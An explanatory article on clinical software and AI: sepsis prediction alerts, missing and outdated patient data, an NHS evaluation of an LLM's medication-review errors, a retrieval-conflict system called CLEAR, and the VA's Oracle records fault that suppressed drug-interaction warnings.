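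San Diego switched on the alert in its two emergency departments in December 2022, and *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. When the risk score crossed a threshold, a nurse who opened the patient's chart saw a warning with the main reasons for it. Nurses each received about 1.65 alerts per month and chose to notify a doctor immediately in response to over half of them.

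The study compared 5,065 septic patients from before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. In the later group, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model that adjusted for season, patient volume, severity and other factors estimated that 11.4% would have died without the alert. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) equals 22 fewer deaths. Compliance with the hospital's checklist for sepsis care rose to 53.4%, against an expected 48.4%.

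Much of the mortality benefit depends on the model's forecast that deaths would have risen without the alert. Actual mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the raw drop was 0.8 points. The forecast may well be right, since sepsis outcomes are worse in winter and the alert ran from December to April. But both departments got the alert at the same time, so there was no comparison group to check it against. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Staff had also spent six months preparing, with surveys and teaching sessions, and the extra attention to sepsis could have saved lives even without the software. The study didn't look at patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they didn't need.

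It also can't show whether abstaining helped, because every patient was exposed to the whole package and no version without the conformal test ran alongside it. The alert fired only for high scores, so an indeterminate hour presumably looked the same to a nurse as a low-risk one. The developers had already written in 2021 that it was not obvious how users should treat the two differently.

A randomised trial of COMPOSER seems feasible, because the same two departments later randomised 66 physicians in a trial that ran until July 2025. That trial tested feedback on the quality of the physicians' sepsis care, not COMPOSER, according to *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*.

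### Reading the notes of borderline patients

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version, which added a language model to read the notes of patients with risk scores between 0.5 and 0.75. These borderline patients are a separate group from the "indeterminate" patients, who have no usable score. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert without the model reading the notes.

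For a borderline patient, the software retrieves relevant passages from the notes and asks the language model whether the patient has each sign on a list, such as fever or a suspected bacterial infection. It asks three times and takes the majority answer. A formula then ranks 19 conditions by likelihood, including severe sepsis and others that resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis. The alert fires if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

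In a test on past patients, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity (the share of septic patients caught) hardly changed, at 72.1% against 72.9%. A later run on 754 live emergency visits gave similar results, though nurses didn't see the alerts. When the language model simply answered whether a borderline patient had sepsis, the system did much worse, with a sensitivity of 34.4%.

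The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the scoring rules were lenient. An alert for a septic patient counted as correct if severe sepsis ranked anywhere in the top five, but an alert for a non-septic patient counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. If it ranked third for a non-septic patient, the alert would still interrupt a nurse but wouldn't count as a false alarm. However, two physicians on the research team reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection, so a doctor might have wanted to see many of these patients anyway.

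Notes can also be missing or incomplete. The software can't read them until someone has started writing them, which may delay an alert. If the notes don't mention a sign, the language model must still answer "yes" or "no" because it has no "not documented" option.

In *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, Gross, Donahue and colleagues (2025) later used COMPOSER's score to sort patients at several hospitals into the risk groups of a sepsis guideline.

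### When nobody ordered the test

Doctors often skip a test because they aren't worried about the patient. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive with a fever. Doctors order a lactate test for the 200 who look ill, and 40 of those have sepsis. Only eight of the other 800 have it. A missing lactate result therefore lowers a patient's estimated risk of sepsis from 4.8%, the rate for the whole group, to 1%. Statisticians call this informative missingness.

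Filling in missing results with the average can mislead a model. If the mean lactate among tested patients is 3, which is above the normal range, this gives 800 mostly healthy untested patients a worrying result. A missingness indicator, an extra input that records whether the test was done, avoids this. A model can learn from it that untested patients are usually at low risk.

But the indicator, like the −1 that some analysts enter for a missing test, reflects the doctor's judgement. It lowers the scores of the eight untested septic patients, who most need an alert. It will also mislead if the hospital starts testing everyone on arrival, or if overstretched night staff skip tests they would normally do.

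Language models don't seem to pick up this kind of evidence unaided. In *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (first posted in December 2025 and since revised), Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi gave several models the laboratory results of 500 heart patients in intensive care and asked for each patient's probability of dying in hospital. They varied how the prompt handled tests not done in the first 48 hours. The table gives the log-loss for four sizes of the same model, in billions of parameters. Log-loss penalizes confident wrong answers most heavily, so lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.693.

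| Prompt | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out missing tests | 1.069 | 0.618 | 0.533 | 0.595 |
| Marks them "Not measured" | 1.047 | 0.633 | 0.534 | 0.572 |
| Tells the model to infer what absence means | 0.878 | 0.609 | 0.568 | 0.644 |
| Explains that absence can suggest a stable patient | 0.836 | 0.507 | 0.426 | 0.489 |

Labelling the blanks made almost no difference, and asking the models to work out what the blanks meant made the two largest models perform worse. Only telling the models explicitly what the blanks meant helped those of every size, and the researchers had supplied that knowledge themselves. The same explanation would be wrong for someone at home who types half of a blood report into a chatbot, because a doctor's judgement did not determine which results were left out.

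Kobayashi and colleagues also added examples of past patients with their outcomes. With the explanation and 50 examples, the smallest model improved from 0.836 to 0.391, but the 14B model worsened from 0.426 to 0.515. The examples made some predictions overconfident, mostly for severely ill patients who survived despite a high predicted risk of death.

### Filling in, asking or abstaining

Imputation always produces a number, and its error depends on how well that guess fits the patient. *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting* (2024) lists several imputation methods that sepsis researchers have used. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between two measurements, which works on past records but not at the bedside, where the second measurement hasn't been taken yet. "Decay-to-default" imputation resembles COMPOSER's weighting.

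A better approach is to track how uncertain the guess is. *An Improved Multi-Output Gaussian Process RNN with Real-Time Validation* (Futoma, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a sepsis model from Duke University that does this. Instead of filling in a single value, the model uses a Gaussian process to represent a range of plausible curves through the measurements. The range is wide where data are sparse, and a neural network makes its prediction from these curves. The range can still be wrong if untested patients differ from tested ones in ways the data don't show.

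The system could also recommend the missing test. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) describes a sepsis tool that does this when its uncertainty passes a threshold. The tool samples plausible values for the missing laboratory results and measures how much its prediction varies. It can then estimate how much each test would reduce that variation and recommend the most informative one. In a simulation on past intensive care records, the algorithm selected only 9.6% of the laboratory results.

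This is usually the best answer when a quick test could change the treatment, but tests cost money, take time and use up the patient's blood. *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units* (2018) notes concerns in medical reviews about over-ordering in intensive care, and cites an estimate that half of the tests could be cut. If a patient's blood pressure is collapsing, the doctor shouldn't hold back antibiotics while the software waits for a lactate result.

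Declining to predict avoids giving a false number, but it is only safe if somebody notices that the model has abstained. If one group of patients tends to get fewer tests, a model that abstains on sparse data will give that group predictions least often, while its accuracy on everyone else looks excellent. An "auditor", a second model that learns where the first tends to be wrong and suppresses those predictions, can create the same problem. A hospital would need to check how often each group gets a prediction as well as how accurate the predictions are.

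These methods work better together. Shashikumar and colleagues suggested in 2021 that COMPOSER could sort its indeterminate cases by risk score and amount of missing data, and recommend extra laboratory tests where appropriate. A nurse could then act on a case even when the model declines to predict.

*Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications* (Salini, Ajee and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned version of this approach. It is the protocol for a trial in Kochi, India, of Smart CABGuard, which monitors patients at home after heart bypass surgery. The software uses a formula with at most eight inputs to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. It is not allowed to impute the most important inputs, such as a previous stroke or how strongly the heart pumps. If one of these is missing, it issues an "incomplete data advisory",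 lowers its stated confidence and prompts a clinician to review the case.

The protocol does not explain where the lower-confidence prediction would come from if the software is not allowed to fill in missing values, since a formula of this kind needs a value for every input. According to another passage, the system excludes incomplete records and uses risk estimates only when the data meet its quality criteria, which sounds more like declining to predict. The researchers will also leave patients with missing key inputs out of the data used to build the formula, so nobody will know how well it works for similar patients.

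The plan for missing daily check-ins is clearer. After 48 hours without one, the patient gets an automatic reminder, and after 72 hours a nurse phones. That seems sensible, because a patient who stops answering may be bored with the app or too ill to use it. The trial's target is 800 patients, with results planned for early 2028. It will compare the whole package with standard care, so researchers won't be able to tell how much the advisory contributed, even if the package clearly succeeds.

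## Outdated and absent facts in language-model medication reviews

COMPOSER gives a measurement less weight as it ages. That works for a heart rate, but someone reviewing a patient's medicines may need to use an entry from 1998 and ignore one from last spring. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model handles such records. The researchers, several of whom work for i.AI, an AI team in the UK government, published 45 examples of the model's mistakes.

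### 277 patients in north-west England

The records came from Cheshire and Merseyside, where the National Health Service (NHS) holds linked data on 2,125,549 adults. The typical patient had 666 entries from family doctors, and about a quarter of all entries dated from before 2012. The data included coded diagnoses, prescriptions, observations and hospital stays. Doctors' free-text notes were not included, although some prescriptions evidently carried short comments.

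At any given moment, only about 0.14% of patients break one of the prescribing safety rules that the researchers used. A small random sample would have contained almost none of them, so the researchers combined three groups of 100:

- patients who had broken a rule since 2020, for example by taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller despite a peptic ulcer
- patients who had broken none but were similar in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with their doctor
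- other patients who had broken none, half of whom the model had flagged

They then dropped 23 patients, mostly because of data problems, which left 277.

The model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, which could run inside the secure environment that held the records. It read each patient's record in date order, listed any problems with the medicines, cited evidence for each problem and proposed a plan. It also estimated the probability that the patient needed an intervention. It had no drug reference or guidelines to consult.

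The researchers could not use the patient record to check the model's answers, as they had hoped, because the medication review codes did not distinguish patients who had needed a change from those who had not. Within three months, 30.8% of medicines changed after reviews whose codes indicated a problem, against 30.2% after reviews whose codes indicated none. One experienced clinician therefore reviewed all 277 patients, using the same record as the model and seeing the model's answer, and marked each problem and plan as right or wrong.

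| What the clinician checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Patients with a problem whom the model flagged | 206 of 206 |
| Patients without a problem whom it left alone | 59 of 71 |
| Flagged patients with a problem for whom it identified every problem correctly | 121 of 206 |
| Of those 121, patients for whom its plan was also correct | 71 of 121 |

The model got everything right for 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%. That figure includes 59 patients for whom the right answer was to do nothing. The model got everything right for 71 of the 206 patients who needed something done, about a third.

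The perfect detection rate probably overstates the model's performance, because the clinician could see the model's answer while judging. The answers often changed when the model was rerun on the same records, and of the patients it had originally not flagged, it again did not flag only 62.9%. A clinician judging independently should agree with each run about equally often, which works out at no more than 87.8% of patients, but this clinician agreed with the displayed run for 95.7%.

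### Acting before checking

Normand and colleagues found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when facts were uncertain | 51 | Withholding a specialist's drug without asking the specialist |
| Applying a guideline without considering the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart medicines that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier |
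| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two tablet strengths as a duplicate when the patient needed both to make up the dose |
| Wrong medical facts | 25 | Calling a heart medicine an opioid |
| Right goal, unsafe steps | 23 | Stopping an antidepressant at once instead of tapering it |

In 42 of the 51 cases of overconfidence, the model acted without gathering information it needed. Sometimes it relied on a historical entry without checking that it was still current, and sometimes it stopped a specialist's drug without seeking advice. The researchers didn't count these separately, so the number caused by outdated entries is unknown. They classified 12 similar failures as "unsafe steps", such as starting a blood thinner without working out the patient's bleeding risk. In total, the model acted too soon in 54 of the 178 failures.

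In one of these cases, a 32-year-old woman was taking the combined contraceptive pill, and her record showed a pregnancy from five months earlier. The model recommended that she stop the pill immediately. The clinician objected that she might no longer be pregnant, or might have lost the pregnancy. A pregnancy entry is certain to go out of date within about nine months, but nothing in the entry shows whether it already has. If the pregnancy had ended, stopping the pill could lead to an unwanted pregnancy. A message telling her to stop because she was pregnant could also be very upsetting if she had miscarried.

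In another case, a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes had high long-term blood sugar and wore a glucose sensor, but her medication list didn't include insulin. The model recommended starting insulin urgently to prevent ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. But people with type 1 diabetes need insulin to stay alive, so she must already have been getting it. The clinician concluded that a hospital supplied it, probably through a pump, and that the family doctor's record didn't include it. If a doctor had followed the model's advice without asking her, she could have ended up with two supplies of insulin and dangerously low blood sugar.

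The prompt included instructions to consider whether each problem was current or historical and a statement that duplicate prescriptions are often deliberate, but the model still made mistakes on both points.

Other parts of the prompt pushed the model towards acting. An intervention had to resolve the safety concern directly, and "refer to specialist" didn't count unless the model also stated what needed to happen. The prompt's example of a good answer was to stop verapamil, a heart drug, immediately. The only failure a clinician later rated as potentially severe was the same recommendation, given for a patient who probably needed the drug to control a fast heart rate. The match may be a coincidence, since the example concerned a different danger. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that instructing the model to be decisive may have contributed to its overconfidence.

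The clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm and 43.5% only mild harm, even if someone had carried out each recommendation without further review.

### Whether asking would have helped

The researchers conclude that such systems need to be able to request more information, for example by calling other software, instead of having to make a recommendation from incomplete data. They couldn't test this because they had less than a month between finalising the system and losing access to the records. The proposal seems sensible, but it would help with only some of the failures.

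The woman with the pregnancy entry is the clearest case for it. Nothing in the stored data that the paper describes could settle whether she was still pregnant, so a better model with the same record could not have known either. The clinician had no more information than the model and concluded that somebody should check. The model could have given a better answer by recommending a pregnancy test, which the prompt allowed when no other action would resolve the problem.

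A search of hospital records might have shown that the woman with diabetes was on insulin. A model could also have inferred this without a search, since someone with type 1 diabetes who attends appointments and monitors her glucose is evidently getting insulin from somewhere.

Sometimes the model failed to use information that was already in the record. A 95-year-old man appeared to be taking two blood pressure drugs of the same type, and the model warned of kidney injury. According to a comment on the prescription, he was taking one only until the other came back into stock. Letting the model ask questions would not have helped here, because it already had the explanation.

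Increasing the model's reasoning didn't help either. On an automated score from 0 to 1, it scored 0.459 with medium reasoning and 0.435 with high reasoning, a difference small enough to be chance. Newer and larger models may well do better, and computing limits prevented the researchers from testing the largest ones available at the time.

### When the medical knowledge is out of date

The 25 failures with wrong medical facts are a different problem from outdated patient information, which concerns one person and which often only that person or their doctors can correct. Outdated medical knowledge affects every patient to whom it applies, and the correction has usually been published. A language model learns most of its medicine during training and isn't automatically updated when a guideline changes afterwards.

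The NHS study doesn't show how many of the 25 errors came from outdated knowledge, and at least one may not have been an error. The model recommended a statin for a woman with ischaemic heart disease, and the paper counts this as a mistake because a calculator put her ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 7.8%, below the 10% threshold. Doctors use that calculator for people who don't yet have cardiovascular disease, so the model may have been right.

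Looking facts up can help, but search results can also be wrong or irrelevant. *CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which a model's memory and the retrieved documents conflicted in 19.2% of cases. In those cases, the memory was right 47.4% of the time and the documents 52.6%, so always trusting either one would give the right answer only about half the time.

CLEAR is a system for deciding between them. It answers each medical question in several steps:

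1. The language model answers from memory.
2. It answers again using 16 passages from a fixed local collection of medical texts.
3. It answers a third time using a web search, and labels the quality of the web sources as high, medium or low according to their authority, date and type.
4. A verifier, normally the same model with different instructions, compares the three answers and their evidence. It can accept an answer that at least two share, keep the one from memory or the local texts, accept the one from the web, or ask for another search.

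The hardest case is when memory and the local texts agree and the web disagrees:

$$a_{\text{param}} = a_{\text{local}} \neq a_{\text{dynamic}}$$

The three answers here come from the model's memory, the local texts and the web. Suppose a regulator cut a drug's maximum dose from 40 mg to 20 mg last month. Memory and the local texts still give 40 mg, and the web gives 20 mg. A majority vote would pick the old dose. Always choosing the newest source would give the correct dose in this case, but it could also wrongly apply a 20 mg limit from a recent page about children's doses to an adult.

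CLEAR has a check for each of these mistakes. If the verifier selects the web answer, an "override guard" allows the change only if the evidence addresses the disagreement, comes from a credible source, explicitly supports the new answer and explains why the old one is less appropriate. The regulator's notice would pass this check, but the page about children would not. If the verifier keeps the old answer despite a plausible challenge, a "challenge audit" re-examines whether the web evidence is strong enough to replace it. When neither answer is convincing, the system runs a limited search on the specific disagreement and decides again.

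Wang and colleagues tested CLEAR with two language models, OpenAI's o3-mini and the smaller Qwen-3.5-9B. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of their ten tests.

| Test | o3-mini, memory only | o3-mini, CLEAR | Qwen, memory only | Qwen, CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (licensing exam questions) | 92.4 | 92.7 | 72.2 | 80.0 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 79.4 | 81.6 | 78.4 | 79.2 |
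| NEJM-QA (specialist exam questions) | 84.1 | 85.0 | 66.6 | 73.7 |
| MedRBench (published patient cases) | 71.3 | 82.4 | 61.1 | 74.7 |
| HealthBench-Hard (health conversations) | 33.3 | 24.2 | 31.8 | 34.4 |

CLEAR helped most where the model did poorly on its own. It greatly lowered o3-mini's score on HealthBench-Hard, apparently because the extra evidence interfered with answers that were already good. A version that planned its searches and repeated them when necessary only brought the score back to 33.3.

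The results support caution about new evidence. When o3-mini relied on the web alone, it scored 87.8 on MedQA and 78.3 on NEJM-QA, lower than it scored from memory. Follow-up searches rarely changed the answer. With Qwen, the system ran 123 of them across three tests and accepted a new answer after only 12.

The large gains on MedRBench are less impressive than they look because its questions come from published case reports, which the search often found. With o3-mini, it found the original report for 60.4% of the diagnosis questions and 75.0% of the treatment questions. Wang and colleagues regard this as normal behaviour for a good search system, and the documents didn't contain the test questions, but a doctor's next patient won't have a published report to find. On NEJM-QA, where an audit found no source documents, the gains over answering from memory were 0.9 points for o3-mini and 7.2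 for Qwen. Part of Qwen's gain may come from GPT-4o, a larger model that carried out the web searches.

None of these tests singles out questions whose answers have changed since the model was trained, so they show how CLEAR handles disagreement in general but not how often it catches outdated knowledge. They also used no patient records. A web search could confirm the current advice on the pill in pregnancy but not whether a particular woman was pregnant.

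### Telling the software what to do with a blank

Users can at least tell the software how to report a missing fact about the patient. Yeh and colleagues found that 12,164 of 80,465 tasks (15.1%) in Scout, Duke's record-search tool, included an instruction about missing data. One user asked for "N/A" in any field that Scout couldn't find, and another asked it to leave an item blank if nobody had noted it.

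The figure is a share of tasks, so a saved prompt that someone ran 500 times counts 500 times. A language model did the labelling, and the researchers didn't estimate its accuracy, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower. Still, it seems safe to say that most requests left the matter to Scout.

Many of those requests didn't need such an instruction, but some of the shortest probably did. One user asked, "is patient on immunotherapy?" If the record doesn't mention immunotherapy, a plain "no" could still be wrong, because the patient might get cancer treatment at another hospital. Busy clinicians can't be expected to include the instruction every time, so the software needs a sensible default.

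The instructions users did write weren't always clear. "N/A" can mean "not available" or "not applicable", and a colleague who reads the form later can't tell which. A blank is worse because it could also mean Scout skipped the field.

A search can miss information that is in the patient's record. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues used a second language model to check Scout's claims against the patient's chart. When people reviewed a subset by hand, they found the chart supported most of the claims the checker had flagged as errors. When a search finds nothing, it is therefore safer for a system to report "not found" by default than "not in the record".

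Scout's findings also depend on how far back it searches. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out the option to search a patient's entire history and replaced it with a two-year window, mainly because of cost. A search of the full history cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days. Users can still search further back by typing in the dates, but a user who accepts the two-year window will miss a severe reaction to penicillin if the only description of it is in a note from 2009.

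### Why one expiry date doesn't work

No single age limit works for deciding which entries the software should ignore as outdated, because facts about a patient go out of date at different rates. A one-year limit would discard the penicillin reaction from 2009 but keep an 11-month-old potassium result. Potassium affects the heart's rhythm, and its level in the blood can change within hours, so the old result is almost no guide to the patient's current level. Shortening the limit to a day would exclude that result along with nearly everything else, and lengthening it to 20 years would keep the allergy along with two decades of old potassium results.

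About three-quarters of the entries in the NHS data dated from 2022 or earlier, so a uniform two-year window at the time of the study would have hidden at least that many.

Facts go out of date for different reasons, and the right response to an old entry varies too. The following examples are illustrations, not clinical rules:

| Entry | What makes it outdated | What to do with an old entry |
|---|---|---|
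| Spleen removed | Nothing | Keep using it |
| Severe reaction to penicillin | The allergy may fade over the years | Keep the warning until a clinician has reassessed it |
| Pregnancy | Birth, loss or termination | Ask the patient or do a test |
| Kidney function | Gradual decline or a sudden illness | Repeat the test if a dose depends on it |
| Potassium | Illness, fluids or a change of medicine | Repeat the test before acting on it |
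| Current medicines | Any change by a doctor or the patient | Ask what the patient is taking |

A fact's age is often only a rough guide to whether it is outdated. Yesterday's potassium result is outdated if the patient has had a potassium drip since, and a discontinued drug can remain on the active medication list for years. A summary can become outdated within minutes if a new result contradicts it.

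The limit should also depend on what happens if the entry is wrong. A patient may get a less suitable antibiotic if the software keeps a penicillin allergy that has faded, but could die if it drops one that still holds, so it makes sense to keep an old allergy entry on fairly weak evidence. Keeping an old potassium result is less safe, because a reassuring value could lead a doctor to prescribe a drug that pushes the level dangerously high.

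The same entry may need different limits on its age for different decisions. One of the NHS patients, a 67-year-old man, had a clinic blood pressure of 140/90 from 19 months earlier and home readings of 124/76. The model recommended starting ramipril, a blood pressure drug. The clinician rejected this because UK guidelines treat home readings as more accurate. The old clinic reading was still useful for showing how his blood pressure had changed, but it was a poor reason to start treatment.

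The software should keep an expired entry, since deleting it would replace outdated information with missing information. For the pregnancy entry, it could show the date and mark the current status as unknown, as Pissarra and Souza would for an old kidney result.

Somebody would still have to choose the limits. For measurements that clinicians repeat often, software can learn them from past patients, as COMPOSER did. Limits for allergies are harder to learn. Doctors seldom retest a patient whose allergy entry they believe, so the data contain few examples of old entries that proved wrong.

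## Conflicting records at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

An age limit can't settle a disagreement between two equally recent entries. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the military, had this problem on a large scale. Between October 2020 and June 2022, it switched five sites to a new record system from Oracle, while 166 medical centers kept the old one, VistA. Veterans may use any VA hospital, so someone who lives in Ohio and spends the winter in Florida could have prescriptions in both systems. The department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) described what happened to such patients' data in *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024).

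### One number for two drugs

VA gives every drug an identifying number. The number has no meaning in itself, so nobody can tell by looking at it whether it stands for aspirin or warfarin. The two systems share these numbers through a database called the Health Data Repository:

1. A doctor at a site with the new system prescribes a drug.
2. After the pharmacy fills the prescription, the new system sends the details, including the drug's number, to the repository.
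3. Later, a doctor at a site with the old system orders another drug for the same patient.
4. The old system fetches the numbers from the repository and compares them with the new order. It warns the doctor if the drugs interact, if the patient is allergic, or if the order duplicates something the patient already has.

About 80% of VA's outpatient prescriptions go through its mail-order pharmacy. When that pharmacy processed two or more prescriptions together for a patient from a site using the new system, an error in Oracle's code could give different drugs the same number as the data was sent to the repository. The new system's own data stayed correct, and patients received the right drugs.

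Suppose a veteran gets warfarin and metformin (a diabetes drug) in one package, and both reach the repository with metformin's number. A doctor at an old-system hospital then prescribes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic from Mrs. Halloran's case. The software reads both records as metformin, so it gives no warning about bleeding. If both drugs had warfarin's number instead, the software would give that warning, but it wouldn't tell a doctor who ordered metformin that the patient was already taking it.

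On 31 March 2023, a doctor at a hospital using the old system saw a false warning that two drugs interacted. Staff noticed the error, and VA specialists traced the fault behind it the same day. The fault had existed for 29 months and had also caused warnings to go missing, which was more dangerous.

Testing could have found the fault earlier. The original test plan covered the transfer of data from the new system to the repository, but nobody verified that the data were still accurate when a doctor at an old-system site used them. David Case repeated this criticism to Congress and said that such tests need to run from start to finish (*Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*, 2024). A test could involve prescribing warfarin to a fictitious patient in the new system, ordering an interacting drug in the old one, and checking whether the warning appears.

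### A patch for new prescriptions only

Oracle corrected the code on 7 April 2023, a week after the discovery. Mail-order prescriptions from that date had the right numbers, but the patch did not change the entries already in the repository. In December 2023, about 120,000 patients still had wrong entries for active prescriptions from before the patch. About 67,000 of them had also received care and prescriptions at hospitals using the old system.

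VA decided to let the wrong entries expire. Its prescriptions last at most a year, so the last wrong ones would lapse by April 2024, and in November 2023 its pharmacy council withdrew a request for Oracle to send corrected data. The council's chairman, Robert Silverman, defended the decision at a House Committee on Veterans' Affairs hearing in February 2024 (transcript, *Electronic Health Record Modernization Deep Dive*, 2025). He said that no process existed for resending the data or correcting them in the repository, and that building one would have taken about six months and drawn money and attention from other repairs.

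This was a reasonable argument in November, when a six-month project would have finished after the entries expired. It had been much weaker in April, when the council began to consider the options, because the same project could have finished by October. VA instead ran a recurring task that deactivated old entries, which removed them from the safety checks. The task waited until an entry was 485 days old, so the last wrong entries would remain until August 2024, four months later than the council had expected.

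Oracle's Mike Sicilia told the hearing that his company had sent ten files between May and November 2023 that corrected the repository. Case said he knew of no fix for the risk his office had described. In a written reply to the inspectors dated two weeks after the hearing, VA confirmed that the old entries still had the wrong numbers, so Sicilia's files may have corrected something else.

The investigation also found other errors in the data from the new system. Some prescriptions were missing or duplicated, some allergy warnings appeared for the wrong drug, and some drugs that doctors had stopped still looked current. VA's reply suggests that stopped drugs looked current because the specification for the link to the old system covered the dispensing of a drug but not later events, such as a doctor stopping it. VA expected to add the missing events in February 2025.

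VA couldn't work out which patients these errors had affected, so it treated everyone with a prescription or an allergy entry from a new-system site as at risk. In September 2023, the count was:

$$190{,}000 + 126{,}000 - 68{,}000 = 248{,}000$$

The first number is patients with a prescription, the second is patients with an allergy entry, and the third is patients with both. The widely repeated figure of 250,000 comes from these counts. It covers people who would be at risk if they visited an old-system hospital, not people whose data were known to be wrong. The inspectors' conclusion, however, describes all 250,000 as having received care at an old-system site.

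Neil Evans, who led VA's record program, told the hearing that VA had found no case of harm from the faulty interaction checks. This is weak reassurance. As late as December 2023, a VA leader knew of no comprehensive plan to review the affected patients' care, so any harm was largely unmeasured rather than ruled out.

### The patient on prednisone

The inspectors did find one patient whose care suffered because of wrong medication data, though the cause was a missing prescription, not a wrong number. After a brain injury, this veteran's body no longer made enough cortisol, a hormone essential for life, so the veteran took prednisone daily to replace it. The veteran's usual site, in Columbus, Ohio, had the new system, but in spring 2023 the veteran entered a residential treatment program at a site with the old one.

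Four days before admission, a pharmacist there reviewed the medicines with the patient and compared them to the data from Columbus. The data did not include the latest prednisone prescription, which was about a month old. The patient's spouse, who helped with medicines and with tasks that required memory, did not take part. On admission, a nurse practitioner reviewed the medicines again, and the patient answered "I don't know" to some questions about what they were for. The nurse practitioner did not order prednisone because an earlier course seemed to have ended at least three months before. The software did warn about two other drugs, but the warning was false and the nurse practitioner overrode it.

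On the fifth day, the patient became withdrawn and then angry, and asked a nurse for prednisone. The nurse said it wasn't on the list. The patient said they would need it for life and, though faint and struggling to focus, found the order on a phone. A local emergency room supplied the drug, and the patient returned to the program that evening.

Staff could have seen the prescription in a separate read-only viewer that shows records from both systems. A busy clinician would probably open it only if something seemed wrong, and the nurse practitioner could not tell from the list that anything was missing.

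### Checking by hand

From 31 March 2023, VA leaders told old-system hospitals to replace the automatic safety checks with manual ones for any patient who had been at a new-system site. The doctor or pharmacist had to establish what the patient was taking and then look up interactions in a drug reference. One VA leader warned that veterans often take 10 to 20 medicines or more. Adding one drug to a list of 15 means looking up 15 pairs, as well as checking for allergies and duplicates, and errors in the list can make the results wrong.

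At first VA had no way to confirm that staff had received these instructions or followed them. It later reported that every site had acknowledged a safety notice from June 2023, but this shows only that the notice arrived. The notice came with a useful reminder that alerts doctors when a patient has been at a new-system site. It is hard to understand why use of the reminder was voluntary. If an automatic check might be using false data, the safest default is for the system to notify the doctor each time. Otherwise, when no interaction warning appears, a doctor will reasonably assume that the drugs are safe together.

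Patients could have helped, but VA was slow to tell them. It drafted a letter asking them to bring their medicines to appointments in the original containers. The letter mentioned "some issues" with how the two systems communicated but not the risk of harm. In August 2023, a review team emailed the plan to regional and hospital leaders, but the plan did not set a date for sending the letters or make anyone responsible for sending them. By late October, the Columbus site had taken no action. In February 2024, VA set a target of May for notifying the patients, and a few days later its officials promised at the hearing to do so.

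### From the pause to the 2026 rollouts

In April 2023, VA paused all further rollouts except the one at the Lovell center near Chicago, which it shares with the military. The center switched in March 2024. VA OIG's *Documentation Deficiencies for Electronic Health Record Interface Testing* (2025) reports that inspectors later sampled 24 of the center's 100 data links and confirmed that VA and Oracle had tested all of them. But testers had recorded tests of four links as "passed" while marking all 177 steps as "no run". VA said its testers had watched another team do the work. The inspectors did not assess whether the links worked for the people using them, so the review can't show whether a fault like the one with the drug numbers would now be found sooner.

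Other problems continued at the first sites. The Spokesman-Review reported that in September 2025, VA told doctors and pharmacists not to use a dose-checking tool, because "users cannot verify which content is correct".

Rollouts resumed in April 2026, and 13 more hospitals had switched by late October. According to MeriTalk's *VA Completes 2026 EHR Rollout With Cleveland, Anchorage Deployments* (2026), the new system now covers more than 780,000 veterans, and VA plans to finish by 2031. Until then, VA will run both systems, and prescriptions will have to keep crossing between them.

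VA's deputy secretary, Paul Lawrence, said in November that there had been no critical safety issues since the 2026 rollouts began, and that prescriptions now transfer with more than 99.9% accuracy (MeriTalk's *VA Deputy Says EHRM Is Working and Back on Track* (2026)). Both claims are VA's own, and the accuracy figure describes the transfer of prescriptions when a hospital switches systems. The 2023 fault affected data sent from the new system to hospitals that had not switched. At 99.9% accuracy, transferring a million prescriptions could still leave 1,000 errors.

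Outsiders would find the figure hard to judge. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges VA to Implement Remaining EHR Recommendations* (2026) reports that VA had fully implemented only 4 of 18 recommendations from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. One of the open recommendations is that VA set performance measures for the quality of the records it moves.

### When a repeated error looks like confirmation

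VA's fault was unusually large, but ordinary medication lists and problem lists are often wrong too. At Columbus, staff filed 566 pharmacy safety reports in the eleven months after the new system arrived. The inspectors found that the software's poor usability contributed to 374 of them (66%), through problems such as inaccurate medication lists. The site's safety manager did not rate any as causing major harm. Such reports don't measure how often errors occur, because staff report only what they notice.

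One of the reports described how nurses at Columbus clicked a button labelled "complete" when they had finished reviewing a patient's medicines. The button actually marked the medicines themselves as complete, which made the orders inactive. The nurses cancelled more than 1,000 orders for nearly 550 patients this way, and the software did not notify the doctors. The button still worked the same way in August 2023, seven months after the report.

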